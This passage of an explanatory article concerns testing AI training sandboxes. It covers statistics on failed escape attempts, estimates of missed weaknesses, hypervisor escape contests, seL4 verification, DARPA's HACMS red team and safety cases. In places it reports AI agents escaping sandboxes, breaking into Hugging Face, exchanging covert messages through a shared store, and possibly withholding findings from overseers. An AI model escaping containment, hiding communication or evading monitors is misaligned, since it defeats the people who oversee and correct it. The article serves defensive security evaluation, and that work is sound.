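Suppose that a tester from some group, such as professional penetration testers, has a probability p of escaping within the ten days. She fails with probability 1 − p, and if n such testers work independently, they all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The higher p is, the less likely it is that everybody fails. Statisticians usually reject any value of p that would make the observed result less than 5 percent likely. The largest value they would keep satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, so

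p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This is the 95 percent upper bound on the escape rate.

| Independent testers, all of whom failed | Upper bound on the escape rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | Just under 5% |

One tester's failure to get out rules out almost nothing. The invented company has two failures, which is not much better. If three in four such testers could get out, both of the company's testers would still fail about one time in 16. To bring the bound under 5 percent, the company would need 59 testers, who at ten days each would take 590 working days. For 20 or more testers, dividing 3 by the number of testers gives nearly the same answer as the formula.

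The 95 percent figure is not the probability that the true rate lies below the bound. To calculate that probability, the company would need to have and defend an opinion about the sandbox from before the exercise. An engineer who has seen twenty similar sandboxes fail should be less reassured by two null results than one who has seen twenty hold.

Even a 5 percent bound is too high for a company that expects many attempts. If each of 100 independent attackers has a 5 percent chance of escaping, the chance that at least one gets out is over 99 percent. To lower the bound to 1 in 10,000, the company would need about 30,000 failed escapes in a row. It could get that many by running a model, and runs of one model under the same conditions fit the formula fairly well because each is an independent draw from the same distribution. But the bound would hold only for that model, with those instructions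 and that budget.

### Testers who resemble each other

Human testers seldom fit the formula so well. Suppose the company hires ten testers from one firm, and the only way out is through the component store. There is a 50 percent chance that the firm's training covers such stores. If it does, each tester has a 50 percent chance of getting out; if it does not, none of them will. Each tester's overall chance of escape is therefore 25 percent. Ten independent testers with that chance would all fail about 6 percent of the time, but these ten would all fail about 50 percent of the time, nearly always because none of them knew to look at the store.

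In the extreme case, where the testers would all try the same things, ten failures count as one and the bound goes back up to 95 percent. Shared tools have a similar effect, because a scanner that misses a weakness for one tester will miss it for her colleagues too. So does a shared briefing, because if the organisers tell everyone that the network filter is the interesting part, the exercise will mostly test the filter. A company that can afford only a few testers should therefore choose people from different firms and backgrounds, and avoid hinting where to look. It still cannot calculate how independent the testers are, so the values in the table are best cases.

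The bound also covers only the group the testers came from. Failures by weaker attackers, however many, don't limit how often a stronger one would escape. For example, a bound calculated from the early failures on SandboxEscapeBench's hardest tasks would not have held for Claude Mythos Preview, which later solved them all. Ruling out escape by attackers of any strength requires a proof, which depends on its own assumptions.

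### Estimating what both testers missed

The testers' lists of weaknesses contain more information than the untouched marker does. Tester A reported 12 weaknesses and tester B reported 10, with 6 on both lists. B therefore found half of what A found. If B was as likely to find a weakness that A had missed as one that A had reported, she probably found about half of all the weaknesses in the sandbox. Her list has 10 entries, so the total is about 20:

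12 × 10 / 6 = 20.

Together they found 16, which leaves about 4 unfound. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. They mark the fish from one catch, release them, and see what share of the next catch is marked.

With numbers this small, the estimate is sensitive to how many weaknesses the lists share. If they had shared 5, the total would be 24, with 7 still unfound, and if they had shared 7, it would be about 17, with 2 unfound. The referee can change the estimate this way by merging or separating a single pair of reports.

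A worse problem arises when some weaknesses are much easier to find than others. Suppose the sandbox has 6 obvious weaknesses, which every tester finds, and 60 obscure ones. Tester A finds the 6 obvious ones and 6 obscure ones. Tester B finds the 6 obvious ones and 4 obscure ones. With 60 to choose from, there is about a 65 percent chance that no obscure weakness appears on both lists. In that case, the company sees lists of 12 and 10 with 6 in common, as before, and estimates that 4 weaknesses remain when there are actually 50.

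The error comes from assuming that B's success with A's list was a good guide to her success with everything else. She was certain to find the obvious weaknesses and unlikely to find any particular obscure one. A weakness that is easy for one tester to find is usually easy for another, so the estimate tends to be too low. Shared training also lowers it by making the lists more alike. But if A specialises in networks and B in credentials, their lists will overlap very little, and the estimate will include many missing weaknesses that may not exist.

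When many people attack the same product, they often find the same weaknesses. At Pwn2Own, a hacking contest described below, three entries succeeded against Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, in May 2026. All three relied at least partly on a weakness that somebody had already reported (Childs, 2026, *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026*). This could mean that Claude Code has few weaknesses left or that everybody finds the same easy ones first, and the results alone cannot show which.

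The company can check for this problem by sorting the weaknesses by difficulty and applying the formula to each group. In the imagined sandbox, the two testers would have found none of the same obscure weaknesses, so the formula would divide by zero and give no estimate for that group, which is less misleading than the answer of 4. A third tester would be of limited help. If she reported 10 weaknesses, about 2 would be new if the original estimate were right, and 3 or 4 if the sandbox had 60 obscure weaknesses. Chance could easily hide that difference.

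The estimate also doesn't measure how serious the missed weaknesses are. All 4 might be trivial, or one might lead straight to the marker. The company should use the number mainly to decide whether to keep looking, and treat it as closer to a minimum than to a best guess.

### Public tests that pay for an escape

Few companies will hire 59 testers, but some organisations invite anyone qualified to try, and pay those who succeed. The researcher starts inside a virtual machine, much as in a containment exercise. A hypervisor is the software that runs virtual machines and keeps them apart. The virtual machine is called the guest, and the physical machine is called the host.

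Google launched kvmCTF in June 2024 to test KVM, a hypervisor built into the core of the Linux operating system and used in Google Cloud. According to Google's *Virtual Escape; Real Reward* (2024), a participant books a time slot, logs in to the only guest on a host, and tries to attack the host from there. She must exploit a previously unknown weakness in KVM itself and retrieve a flag to prove that she succeeded. A full escape earns $250,000. Google also pays for partial results, from $100,000 for being able to write anywhere in the host's memory down to $10,000 for a limited ability to read it. These results show how far a participant got even if she did not fully escape.

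Dark Reading's *Google opens 250K bug bounty contest for VM hypervisor* adds that Google pays only the first successful submission. Attacks that begin in QEMU, a separate program that imitates a computer's hardware, do not qualify. Nobody had submitted anything when the article was published.

Two years later, Google paid for a way to escape a KVM virtual machine, as Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026) reports. The weakness, called Januscape, had been in the code since 2010, according to SC Media's *Linux bug dormant for 16 years can cause a VM escape*. It is in an old part of KVM that most systems skip but that is used when one virtual machine runs inside another. Few people had reviewed this code because the feature is optional. Anyone who tested KVM during those 16 years and missed the weakness could truthfully have reported a null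 result.

Januscape also matters for the invented company's design, which puts the replica inside a second sandbox for safety. If both sandboxes are virtual machines, running one inside the other requires a feature that the original training system may never use. A tester might then escape through a weakness that the original does not expose, so the company should add this to its list of known differences.

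Pwn2Own is a longer-running contest in which researchers demonstrate attacks live in front of the organiser, Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative. Under the 2026 rules for virtualisation, an attack must start inside the guest virtual machine and run code of the contestant's choosing on the host or in the hypervisor. Contestants must use weaknesses that neither the vendor nor the organiser has seen, although the organiser may pay a reduced prize for known ones. They have three attempts of ten minutes each. For some targets, they can win an extra $50,000 if the attack also takes over another virtual machine on the same hypervisor.

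| Target | Prize in 2026 | Recorded outcome |
|---|---|---|
| KVM | $50,000 | No attempt listed in 2026 |
| VMware ESXi | $150,000 | No escape before 2025, two in 2025, one in 2026 |
| Microsoft Hyper-V Client | $250,000 | Nobody tried in 2017; no attempt listed in 2026 |

ESXi, a hypervisor for servers, has the most instructive record. Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Vancouver 2019* (2019) and *Pwn2Own Vancouver 2024* (2024) both list it with a prize of $150,000, and it was also a target in 2020, 2021 and 2022. In May 2025, Nguyen Hoang Thach of the security firm STARLabs escaped from it using a single weakness. *Pwn2Own Berlin 2025* (Childs, 2025) calls this a first in the contest's history. VMware (2025) confirms it and reports that a different team escaped from ESXi the next day. Thach escaped again in 2026, also took over another virtual machine, and won $200,000.

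A contest without a winner may have had no attempts, so it would have been a mistake to count those five earlier contests as five independent failures and put the upper bound at 45 percent. The Zero Day Initiative observes that nobody tried Hyper-V in 2017 and that this often happens with a new target. Researchers may also take their work elsewhere. In 2026 kvmCTF offered five times as much as Pwn2Own for a KVM escape, so the lack of KVM entries in May doesn't show that nobody had an escape.

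Even a failed attempt on stage is weak evidence that a system is secure. Ten minutes is hardly long enough to find an attack, so contestants arrive with one prepared, and when they fail, it is usually because the attack did not work in time. In 2025 one contestant ran out of time on the hypervisor Oracle VirtualBox on the same day that another team escaped from it. On the last day of the 2026 contest, one attempt to escape from ESXi failed and another succeeded. Childs records the same pattern on the first day for NVIDIA's software for running containers and for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. (Contestants attack coding agents from outside, for example through a web page that the agent reads, so they do not take the agent's place.) In each of these four cases, a company that had watched only the failed attempt would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

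Private companies run similar programmes. Cybernews' *Massive zero-day* (2026) reports that the cloud company Vercel paid a researcher $50,000, its maximum, for an escape from the virtual machines in its sandbox product. One engineer objected that the same discovery could fetch $1 million on the black market. If he is roughly right, a $50,000 prize may go unclaimed because someone who has found an escape can sell it for more elsewhere.

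Clubic's *Alerte maximale dans le cloud* gives a more cautious account of what appears to be the same weakness, called PwnEscape. On Vercel's real systems, the researchers demonstrated only a leak of the host's memory. They took full control of a host only on their own laboratory machines. Both results are serious. The leak disproves the claim that a guest on Vercel's systems cannot read the host's memory, and the takeover shows that an attacker can gain control of a similar host. Neither result establishes whether the full attack would have worked on Vercel's systems.

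Clubic also places the weakness in Linux's network handling, outside KVM itself, so it probably would not have qualified for kvmCTF, even though the attacker ends up controlling the same host. Google can reasonably restrict its programme to the code it wants to test, but a company that relies on KVM for containment also has to worry about everything around KVM. An unclaimed kvmCTF prize would not have shown whether this route was secure.

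The researchers found PwnEscape in three days, with an automated system that used GPT-5.6 Sol and cost less than $700 in model use. People directed the search and checked the results. Jacob Krell, a security director quoted by SC Media, expects more weaknesses that are 10 or 15 years old to surface over the next 12 to 18 months as automated analysis reaches neglected code. *KVM 가상화 환경서 VM 탈출 취약점 공개* (2026), a Seoul Shinmun article that also promotes a repair service, reports that another KVM escape, Zapscape, was already public by early September, along with code to demonstrate it. A null result from unassisted testers in 2024 gives little assurance against an attacker with that kind of help.

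These programmes are still useful to a company choosing a hypervisor. They attract specialists it could not hire, show that escapes exist and lead vendors to fix them. But the results leave out everyone who searched for months, found nothing and never registered, so nobody can work out an escape rate. A company that runs its own exercise knows how many people tried and can publish the number.

### What to report after a null result

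To make a null result usable, the company has to say how long the testers worked, what they were able to do, what access they had, which routes they tried, and which version of the system they attacked. The invented company's entries might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hours | 80 for each of two testers: about 25 on the network filter, 20 on the component store, 20 on credentials and 15 on account permissions |
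| Skills | Both experienced in testing cloud systems; neither has found an unknown weakness in a hypervisor; each found 7 of 10 planted weaknesses in a practice sandbox |
| Access | The agent's account, tools and task files; full documentation from day 6; no AI assistant |
| Routes tried | By class, with the furthest point reached on each and the reason for stopping |
| System version | Software versions, network rules and optional features in force throughout; known differences from the original |
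| Result | Marker not reached; 16 weaknesses, 6 of them found by both testers |

The total number of hours matters less than how the testers divided them. If tester A had spent 75 of her 80 hours on the network filter, her failure to get out would be decent evidence about the filter and almost none about credentials. It is easy to work out from the session log how the hours were divided.

The testers' skill is the hardest item to describe. Job titles and certificates are a rough guide, and the testers' firm has a commercial interest in making them sound impressive. A practice sandbox with planted weaknesses measures skill more directly. If the testers found 7 of 10, readers know that they miss things and can ask which three they missed. If all three were in the component store, the null result there deserves little weight.

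Why a tester stopped pursuing an escape route matters as much as how far they got. If they stopped because they ran out of time or had to obey a rule, the attempt is no evidence that the boundary works.

The version has to include settings as well as software. Pwn2Own's rules are a good model because they name the exact release of each operating system and exclude certain components, such as the one that speeds up 3D graphics. As Januscape shows, one optional feature can decide whether a weakness is within reach. A version also goes out of date quickly. VMware (2026) published its repair for the ESXi weakness on 29 July, more than ten weeks after Thach had demonstrated it. A company that installs such a repair closes one route but also changes the system its testers examined, so it should say which results it still relies on and why the change does not affect them.

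The company can then write that two testers with these skills failed to leave this version of the replica in 80 hours each, and that the upper bound on the escape rate for similar testers is at best 78 percent. This sounds less impressive than "the sandbox is secure", but readers can check it and a later exercise can improve on it.

The company should also disclose how many exercises it has run, including those in which somebody got out. If each tester has a 50 percent chance of escaping and the company runs five independent exercises with one tester each, there is a 97 percent chance that at least one tester will fail to escape. If the company publishes only that result, readers cannot know about the other four exercises.

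## How should the findings be weighed against formal security analysis?

Even if ten testers fail, an eleventh might succeed. A proof can rule out the attacks it covers, but only for a mathematical description of the system, so somebody still has to check that the real system matches that description. Security engineers also use two looser kinds of formal analysis, structured threat modelling and safety cases, and a tester's findings bear on each differently.

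### What each kind of analysis concludes

In structured threat modelling, engineers draw the system, mark what needs protecting, and ask who could misuse each connection and what would stop them. They then list the threats, each with a defence or a reason for accepting the risk. The list can miss threats if the drawing is incomplete or the engineers don't think of them. The invented company's engineers, for example, did not ask whether agents could leave each other notes in the component store.

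Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system meets a written specification, given stated assumptions. A sandbox's specification might require that a program in one compartment can never change data in another. If the assumptions hold, the proof covers every possible input, including attacks nobody has thought of yet, but only for the properties in the specification.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a report that argues, with evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given operational context. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. The evidence can include proofs, test results, operating records and expert judgement, so a safety case can cover staff and procedures that no theorem describes. Its conclusion is less certain than a theorem's, because a reader can accept all the evidence and still reject the argument.

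### What the seL4 proofs cover

The best-known verified software for isolating programs is seL4, a microkernel. A kernel is the core of an operating system and has full control of the hardware. A microkernel can be small because it leaves as much work as possible to the programs that run on it, and seL4 has only about 10,000 lines of C code. It can serve as a hypervisor, running a whole Linux system in a compartment beside more trusted software.

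The central theorem is functional correctness, which means that the C code behaves only in ways its specification predicts. According to seL4's overview of its proofs, the kernel is therefore free of several common kinds of programming error that attackers exploit, such as writing past the end of a block of memory.

Further theorems concern isolation. A program on seL4 can act on something only if it holds a capability, a token that names the thing and states what the holder may do with it. The system's designers write a policy stating which components have authority over which others. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article by members of the team behind seL4, describes what follows for a suitable policy:

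- No component will ever gain more authority than the policy gives it.
- No component can change data that the policy does not let it change.
- Under stricter settings, no component can learn anything about another without permission, except through differences in timing.

If component A may only send messages to component B, for instance, A can change only its own data, B's message buffer and the record of what B is currently doing, whatever code A runs.

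The last theorem answers part of Lampson's question from 1973. It covers covert channels in which one program leaves a trace in the kernel's memory for another to read, but not his example of a program that varies its load on the machine.

These guarantees took a lot of work. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017) report in *The HACMS program* that the team needed about two person-years to design and write the kernel and 11 more to prove it correct. Research on the methods and tools took another nine. The proof is about 480,000 lines long, or 48 lines for every line of C. Even if effort grew only in proportion to size, proving a million lines of code would take about 1,100 person-years, and Linux has tens of millions of lines. Some other projects took less effort for their size, and Fisher and colleagues suggest that a microkernel is unusually hard to specify and to divide into separately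 provable parts. Still, they put the practical limit for the most demanding methods at around 100,000 lines, and thought it unlikely that anyone would ever verify all software this thoroughly.

According to *A survey on formal specification and verification of separation kernels* (2015), the team found 160 bugs in the C code, 16 during testing and 144 during verification. The split depends on how much testing the team did before it began the proof, so it doesn't show that testing finds a tenth of all bugs in general. But the figures illustrate how much a proof can reveal in code that has already passed some tests.

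### What the proofs leave to others

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the premises in plain language. The hardware must work as the model predicts, and nobody may have tampered with it. Real hardware sometimes falls short. In some memory chips, for example, repeated access to one row of cells can change data in a neighbouring row, whatever the software's permissions are.

The proofs also assume that some low-level code is correct, including about 340 lines of assembly on one type of processor and about 1,200 lines that start the kernel. People have reviewed this code by hand. Some devices can write to memory without going through the processor, and the proofs assume that these are absent or behave properly. A company that connects a fast network card to its server therefore has to verify separately that the card and its driver cannot overwrite the kernel.

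The team knows that its model leaves out real timing channels. Researchers have been working to add protection against timing leaks to the kernel and its proofs, but software alone cannot close all of these channels on some common processors, which offer no way to clear all the internal state through which one program can affect another's speed.

A realistic system contains tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities, and a mistake in setting them up could violate the intended policy even if the kernel works perfectly. The team's tools therefore generate the set-up from a diagram of components and prove that the two agree. The team has also proved that a model of the program that installs the set-up is correct, but not yet that the program's code is. Not every property holds on every type of processor, so a company has to check whether the team has verified its particular configuration.

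seL4 argues that such assumptions are not weaknesses, because stating them reduces what people must trust from thousands of lines of code to a few specific items. This is a fair point, and the list is also useful to a tester, who can concentrate on the items without a proof.

### A red team inside the helicopter

DARPA, the US military's research agency, combined the two kinds of evidence in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which aimed to build vehicle software that attackers could not exploit. The programme assumed that attackers had complete knowledge of the design and source code but no physical access. Researchers developed their methods on vehicles anyone could study, including a small quadcopter, then transferred them to restricted ones, including Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without pilots.

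In 2013 professional testers attacked the original versions of the vehicles to establish a baseline and found serious weaknesses in every one. They took control of the quadcopter from its operator during a flight, and they gained enough access to the helicopter that they could have crashed it or sent it anywhere they liked.

The researchers then rewrote most of the quadcopter's software in a language designed to prevent memory errors. They proved, among other things, that the quadcopter discards any message without valid authentication. The red team returned for six weeks with the source code and all the design documents, but failed to break in by radio.

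In the next phase, the researchers installed seL4 on the quadcopter's mission computer, which communicates with the ground and directs the flight plan. They divided the computer into two compartments. One held the security-critical code, and the other ran ordinary Linux with an unverified camera application. Boeing's engineers set up the helicopter in a similar way. This time the red team also started with full administrator control of the Linux compartment, so it could run any code there.

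| Stage | Red team's access | Time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original vehicles | Unrestricted use of the vehicles, documentation and source code | Six weeks | Serious weaknesses in all of them |
| Phase 1, quadcopter | Remote attack, with source code and design documents | Six weeks | No break-in |
| Phase 2, quadcopter and helicopter | Remote attack, and separately full control of the Linux compartment | Six weeks | No remote break-in, no escape from the compartment, no disruption of the vehicle |

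In one test, the red team attacked from inside the quadcopter while it was flying. The attack destroyed the camera application, as expected, but the flight controls kept working.

In the final phase, the researchers added software to keep the helicopter within a set area. In February 2017, the helicopter flew near a Boeing site in Arizona with a safety pilot on board, while malicious camera software and a virus from a maintenance worker's USB stick attacked the mission computer. The attacks compromised some subsystems, but the helicopter completed its course safely and the pilot did not touch the controls.

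HACMS is the closest published example of an assumed-breach exercise against verified containment, but the red team never attempted the same inside attack before and after the changes, because the original vehicles had no sealed compartment to start from. The programme also changed several things at once. The quadcopter had already resisted six weeks of remote attack in Phase 1, before it had seL4, which suggests that the rewritten code and the authentication account for much of the protection against outsiders. Both accounts come from people with an interest in the programme's success, since Fisher and Launchbury helped to manage it and the other article is by developers of the kernel.

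One team's failure to get out is almost worthless as statistical evidence, by the calculation in the previous section. But this failure is more informative than that of the invented company's testers, because the red team had three times as long, complete documentation and administrator control. The baseline had also shown that professional testers could find serious weaknesses in such vehicles, at least before the rewrite.

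The proof explains why the red team could not get through the kernel. The exercise tested parts of the argument that had not been proved. For example, no theorem connected the kernel's isolation to the overall claim that the helicopter would fly safely, and the theorems about communication between components covered only one of several methods. An attacker inside the Linux compartment could also send false data to the mission-planning component, so that component had to check whatever it received. The developers wrote that the exercise helped them look for assumptions and interface problems they might have missed.

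An AI agent with administrator control of its own sandbox starts in much the same position as that red team. But the camera application needed only a narrow connection to the rest of the helicopter, while a coding agent's sandbox has many more openings. A verified kernel under OpenAI's sandboxes would probably not have prevented the escape in July 2026, because the agents left through a service they had permission to use.

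### The dispute over provable safety

Some researchers want to extend proof from kernels to advanced AI. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, argue that this is the only path to AI that people can reliably control. They reason that even a superhuman AI cannot do what is mathematically impossible. They add that people don't have to trust the AI that writes a proof, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one, and a small, simple program can check it.

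*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes basing a safety guarantee on a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, and a specification of which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a certificate, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification if the world model is accurate.

Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that a proof is about symbols, not the physical world. A strong guarantee about the world would require models and measurements far more detailed than any available for the most important dangers, many of which involve people and biology. A guarantee for a physical machine would also require continuing inspection, because someone could alter the machine after the proof was finished.

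The seL4 team concedes much of this. On its assumptions page, it accepts that some premises about the physical world will always remain and that people have to check them by other means, but it adds that faulty hardware is a problem for tests too. On this view, a proof with written premises should be compared with a test whose premises are mostly unwritten. Anthropic is closer to Dickson on the larger question. In its sketches of safety cases for a hypothetical dangerous model, it says a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety is probably infeasible.

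How much the dispute matters for containment depends on the boundary. The separation between two compartments of one computer suits a proof well, because engineers designed the hardware and software and can describe them precisely. seL4 shows that such a proof is possible, and HACMS shows that engineers who are not specialists in proof can use the result. A human approver is at the other extreme. Nobody has a mathematical model of how a person decides whether to approve a request, so no theorem will establish that an AI cannot persuade the approver.

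If AI can write the next 480,000 lines of proof, as Tegmark and Omohundro hope, verifying a kernel will take people far less work. But people would still have to decide what the specification should require, and several containment designs went wrong at this step in 2026. Even a perfect proof that agents could reach nothing except the component store would not have stopped 1,200 of them from using it to exchange messages.

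Work in 2026 has so far supported a more modest position than either Tegmark and Omohundro's or their critics'. Researchers are extending the seL4 proofs to cover timing, which addresses one known gap in a digital boundary. OpenAI has taken up safety cases, which can use proofs where available and other evidence elsewhere.

### How a tester's findings enter a safety case

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts arguments for an AI system's safety into four categories. A developer can argue that the system cannot cause a catastrophe, that control measures would stop it from causing one, that it can be trusted not to try, or, for much more powerful systems, that credible AI advisers judge it safe. A containment exercise with a human tester bears mainly on the control argument. It does not show whether the model could cause harm or can be trusted, because the model takes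 no part in the exercise.

The invented company might want to argue that it can train its next model in the sandbox for six months without the model affecting outside machines. No single piece of evidence supports that, so the company divides the claim into parts:

| Claim | Main evidence | What the two testers add |
|---|---|---|
| Programs cannot leave the virtual machine | The hypervisor's record, or a proof if the company uses a verified one | Little; neither tester specialises in hypervisors |
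| The network filter allows traffic only to the component store | An automatic check of the rules in force | Moderate support from about 50 hours of failed attempts |
| Agents cannot exchange data through the store | A test with two sandboxes | None; the original rules forbade contact between testers |
| Staff would stop an agent that got out | An unannounced exercise with the staff at work | None; all staff were out of scope |
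| The training system matches the replica | A comparison of versions and settings | A list of known differences |

The table makes it harder for the company to treat a null result, such as ten days of failed attempts, as evidence about the whole system, because someone has to enter the result beside a particular claim.

The testers' successes are usually more informative than their failures. Each of the 16 weaknesses they found contradicts something the company believed about its sandbox. The company should record which claim each weakness affected, how it repaired the weakness and whether a new tester could get around the repair. It should also record the estimate that the testers missed at least four more weaknesses, as evidence against its own conclusion. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as "defensible" arguments that a system is acceptably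 safe to deploy in a given context. An argument that omits known evidence against it is hard to defend once a reviewer finds the testers' report.

A tester can also check whether two safeguards fail independently. Suppose the filter lets one attempt in ten through, and monitoring misses one escape in ten. If the failures are independent, an agent gets out unnoticed in one attempt in a hundred. But if one attempt in twenty exposes a credential that lets the agent change the filter and switch off the monitor, the true rate is at least one in twenty. A tester who follows the stolen credential may find this connection in an afternoon, even if the company has missed it through months of testing the filter and the monitor separately.

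Replaying an old attack can provide evidence about the monitoring. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI ran the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident through its new safeguards. The safeguards raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents had broken into Hugging Face. This is good evidence that the new monitoring can catch that attack, but weaker evidence about the next one, because the engineers built the system knowing what had happened in July, and a recorded agent cannot change its behaviour to avoid the new monitor.

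### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

Most writing on safety cases concerns the decision to release a system. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes applying the idea earlier, with structured safety documentation in place before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (In reinforcement learning, a model improves by trying tasks and receiving rewards for success.) Ideally the documents would be full safety cases, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". The company acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

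In its guidelines, OpenAI proposes repeatedly red-teaming the sandboxes, the infrastructure that hosts them and the outer defences, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. After a safety analysis, unfinished versions of the model in training would do this red-teaming. OpenAI would also red-team every service the model could touch, which would bring shared services like the component store into scope.

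*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the journalist 卜, describes how the safety case for a training run is reviewed. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the case and writes a dissent, which includes an independent estimate of the risk. The training team must answer it. Senior leaders then examine the case, and the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist can each veto the run. Auditors must have enough access to check the evidence. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security weakness, a plan for pausing all affected runs takes effect immediately.

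A tester's report fits naturally in the written dissent. The training team has an interest in describing the sandbox as sound, and a tester who has just spent two weeks attacking it is well placed to disagree. Her findings could also trigger the pause, but the company has to decide beforehand which findings are serious enough. Otherwise, people will argue after every report about whether to stop a costly training run.

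OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company had introduced safety cases as a process by 18 November. Teams of its strongest models now continuously try to reach the internet, escape from their sandboxes or contact agents they should be isolated from. OpenAI concludes from the Hugging Face incident that it should not rely on sandboxing alone, and combines it with monitoring and other safeguards.

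Neither document explains people's role in attacking the containment. Since a model may withhold what it finds, a human tester would be a useful independent check for a safety case, especially if she chose which services to examine.

It is too early to judge how well the proposal works. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, so they do not cover the use of finished models inside or outside the company. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubts that they would be enough but thinks full implementation would put OpenAI far ahead of current practice. OpenAI has not published a completed safety case in these posts, so outsiders cannot see how much weight it gives to red-team results.

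### When a proof and a tester disagree

If a tester escapes from a system that someone has proved secure, and the referee can repeat the escape, then a premise or the specification is wrong. The company should not use the proof to dismiss the finding. It should check for the error in this order, roughly from most to least likely: whether the actual settings differ from the verified ones, whether the policy permitted what the tester did, and whether the escape route ran through hardware, a device or low-level code that the proof assumed to be correct. It is possible that the proof was checked incorrectly, but this is much less likely, and the seL4 project advises worrying about the assumptions first.

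One real example is CompCert, a compiler (a program that translates source code into instructions for the processor) with a proof that its output does what the source code specifies. In 2011, Regehr and his colleagues reported 325 bugs that they had found by testing C compilers with randomly generated programs, and some of the bugs were in CompCert. Fisher and colleagues explain that CompCert's bugs were in a part that the proof did not cover and in its model of the hardware. In about six years of computing time, the testers found no errors in the verified middle section of the kind they had found in every other compiler. The bugs showed that two assumptions were false but did not invalidate the theorem, and the developers later repaired and verified the faulty part.

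If the referee cannot repeat the escape, the proof is a good reason to suspect a mistake in the report. The tester may have read the marker through a second connection that the organisers forgot to close. The log should show what happened, and the company should keep the finding open until it does.

A null result does not fill a gap in a proof. Suppose the proof does not cover a particular device driver, and the engineers think there is a 50 percent chance that the driver contains a usable weakness. A tester who would find such a weakness half the time examines the driver and finds nothing. The probability of a weakness falls from 50 to 33 percent:

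0.5 × 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 1/3.

A second, independent tester with the same skill and the same result would bring it down to 20 percent. That is useful, but it doesn't justify labelling the driver "verified and tested" as though it were as secure as the kernel. The tester's time was still well spent on the driver, because attacking the verified part directly would have repeated work that the proof had already done better.

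Finally, a proof does not cover a system set up differently from its specification. An update, an additional device or an optional feature can create such a difference. In September 2026 a misconfiguration gave one of OpenAI's models access to the internet during training, and a proof about the intended settings would not have prevented this. The company therefore needs to compare the running system with the verified configuration before each training run and after every change. If they differ, it should treat the changed part as unproved, and have a tester examine it, until someone restores the settings or extends the proof.
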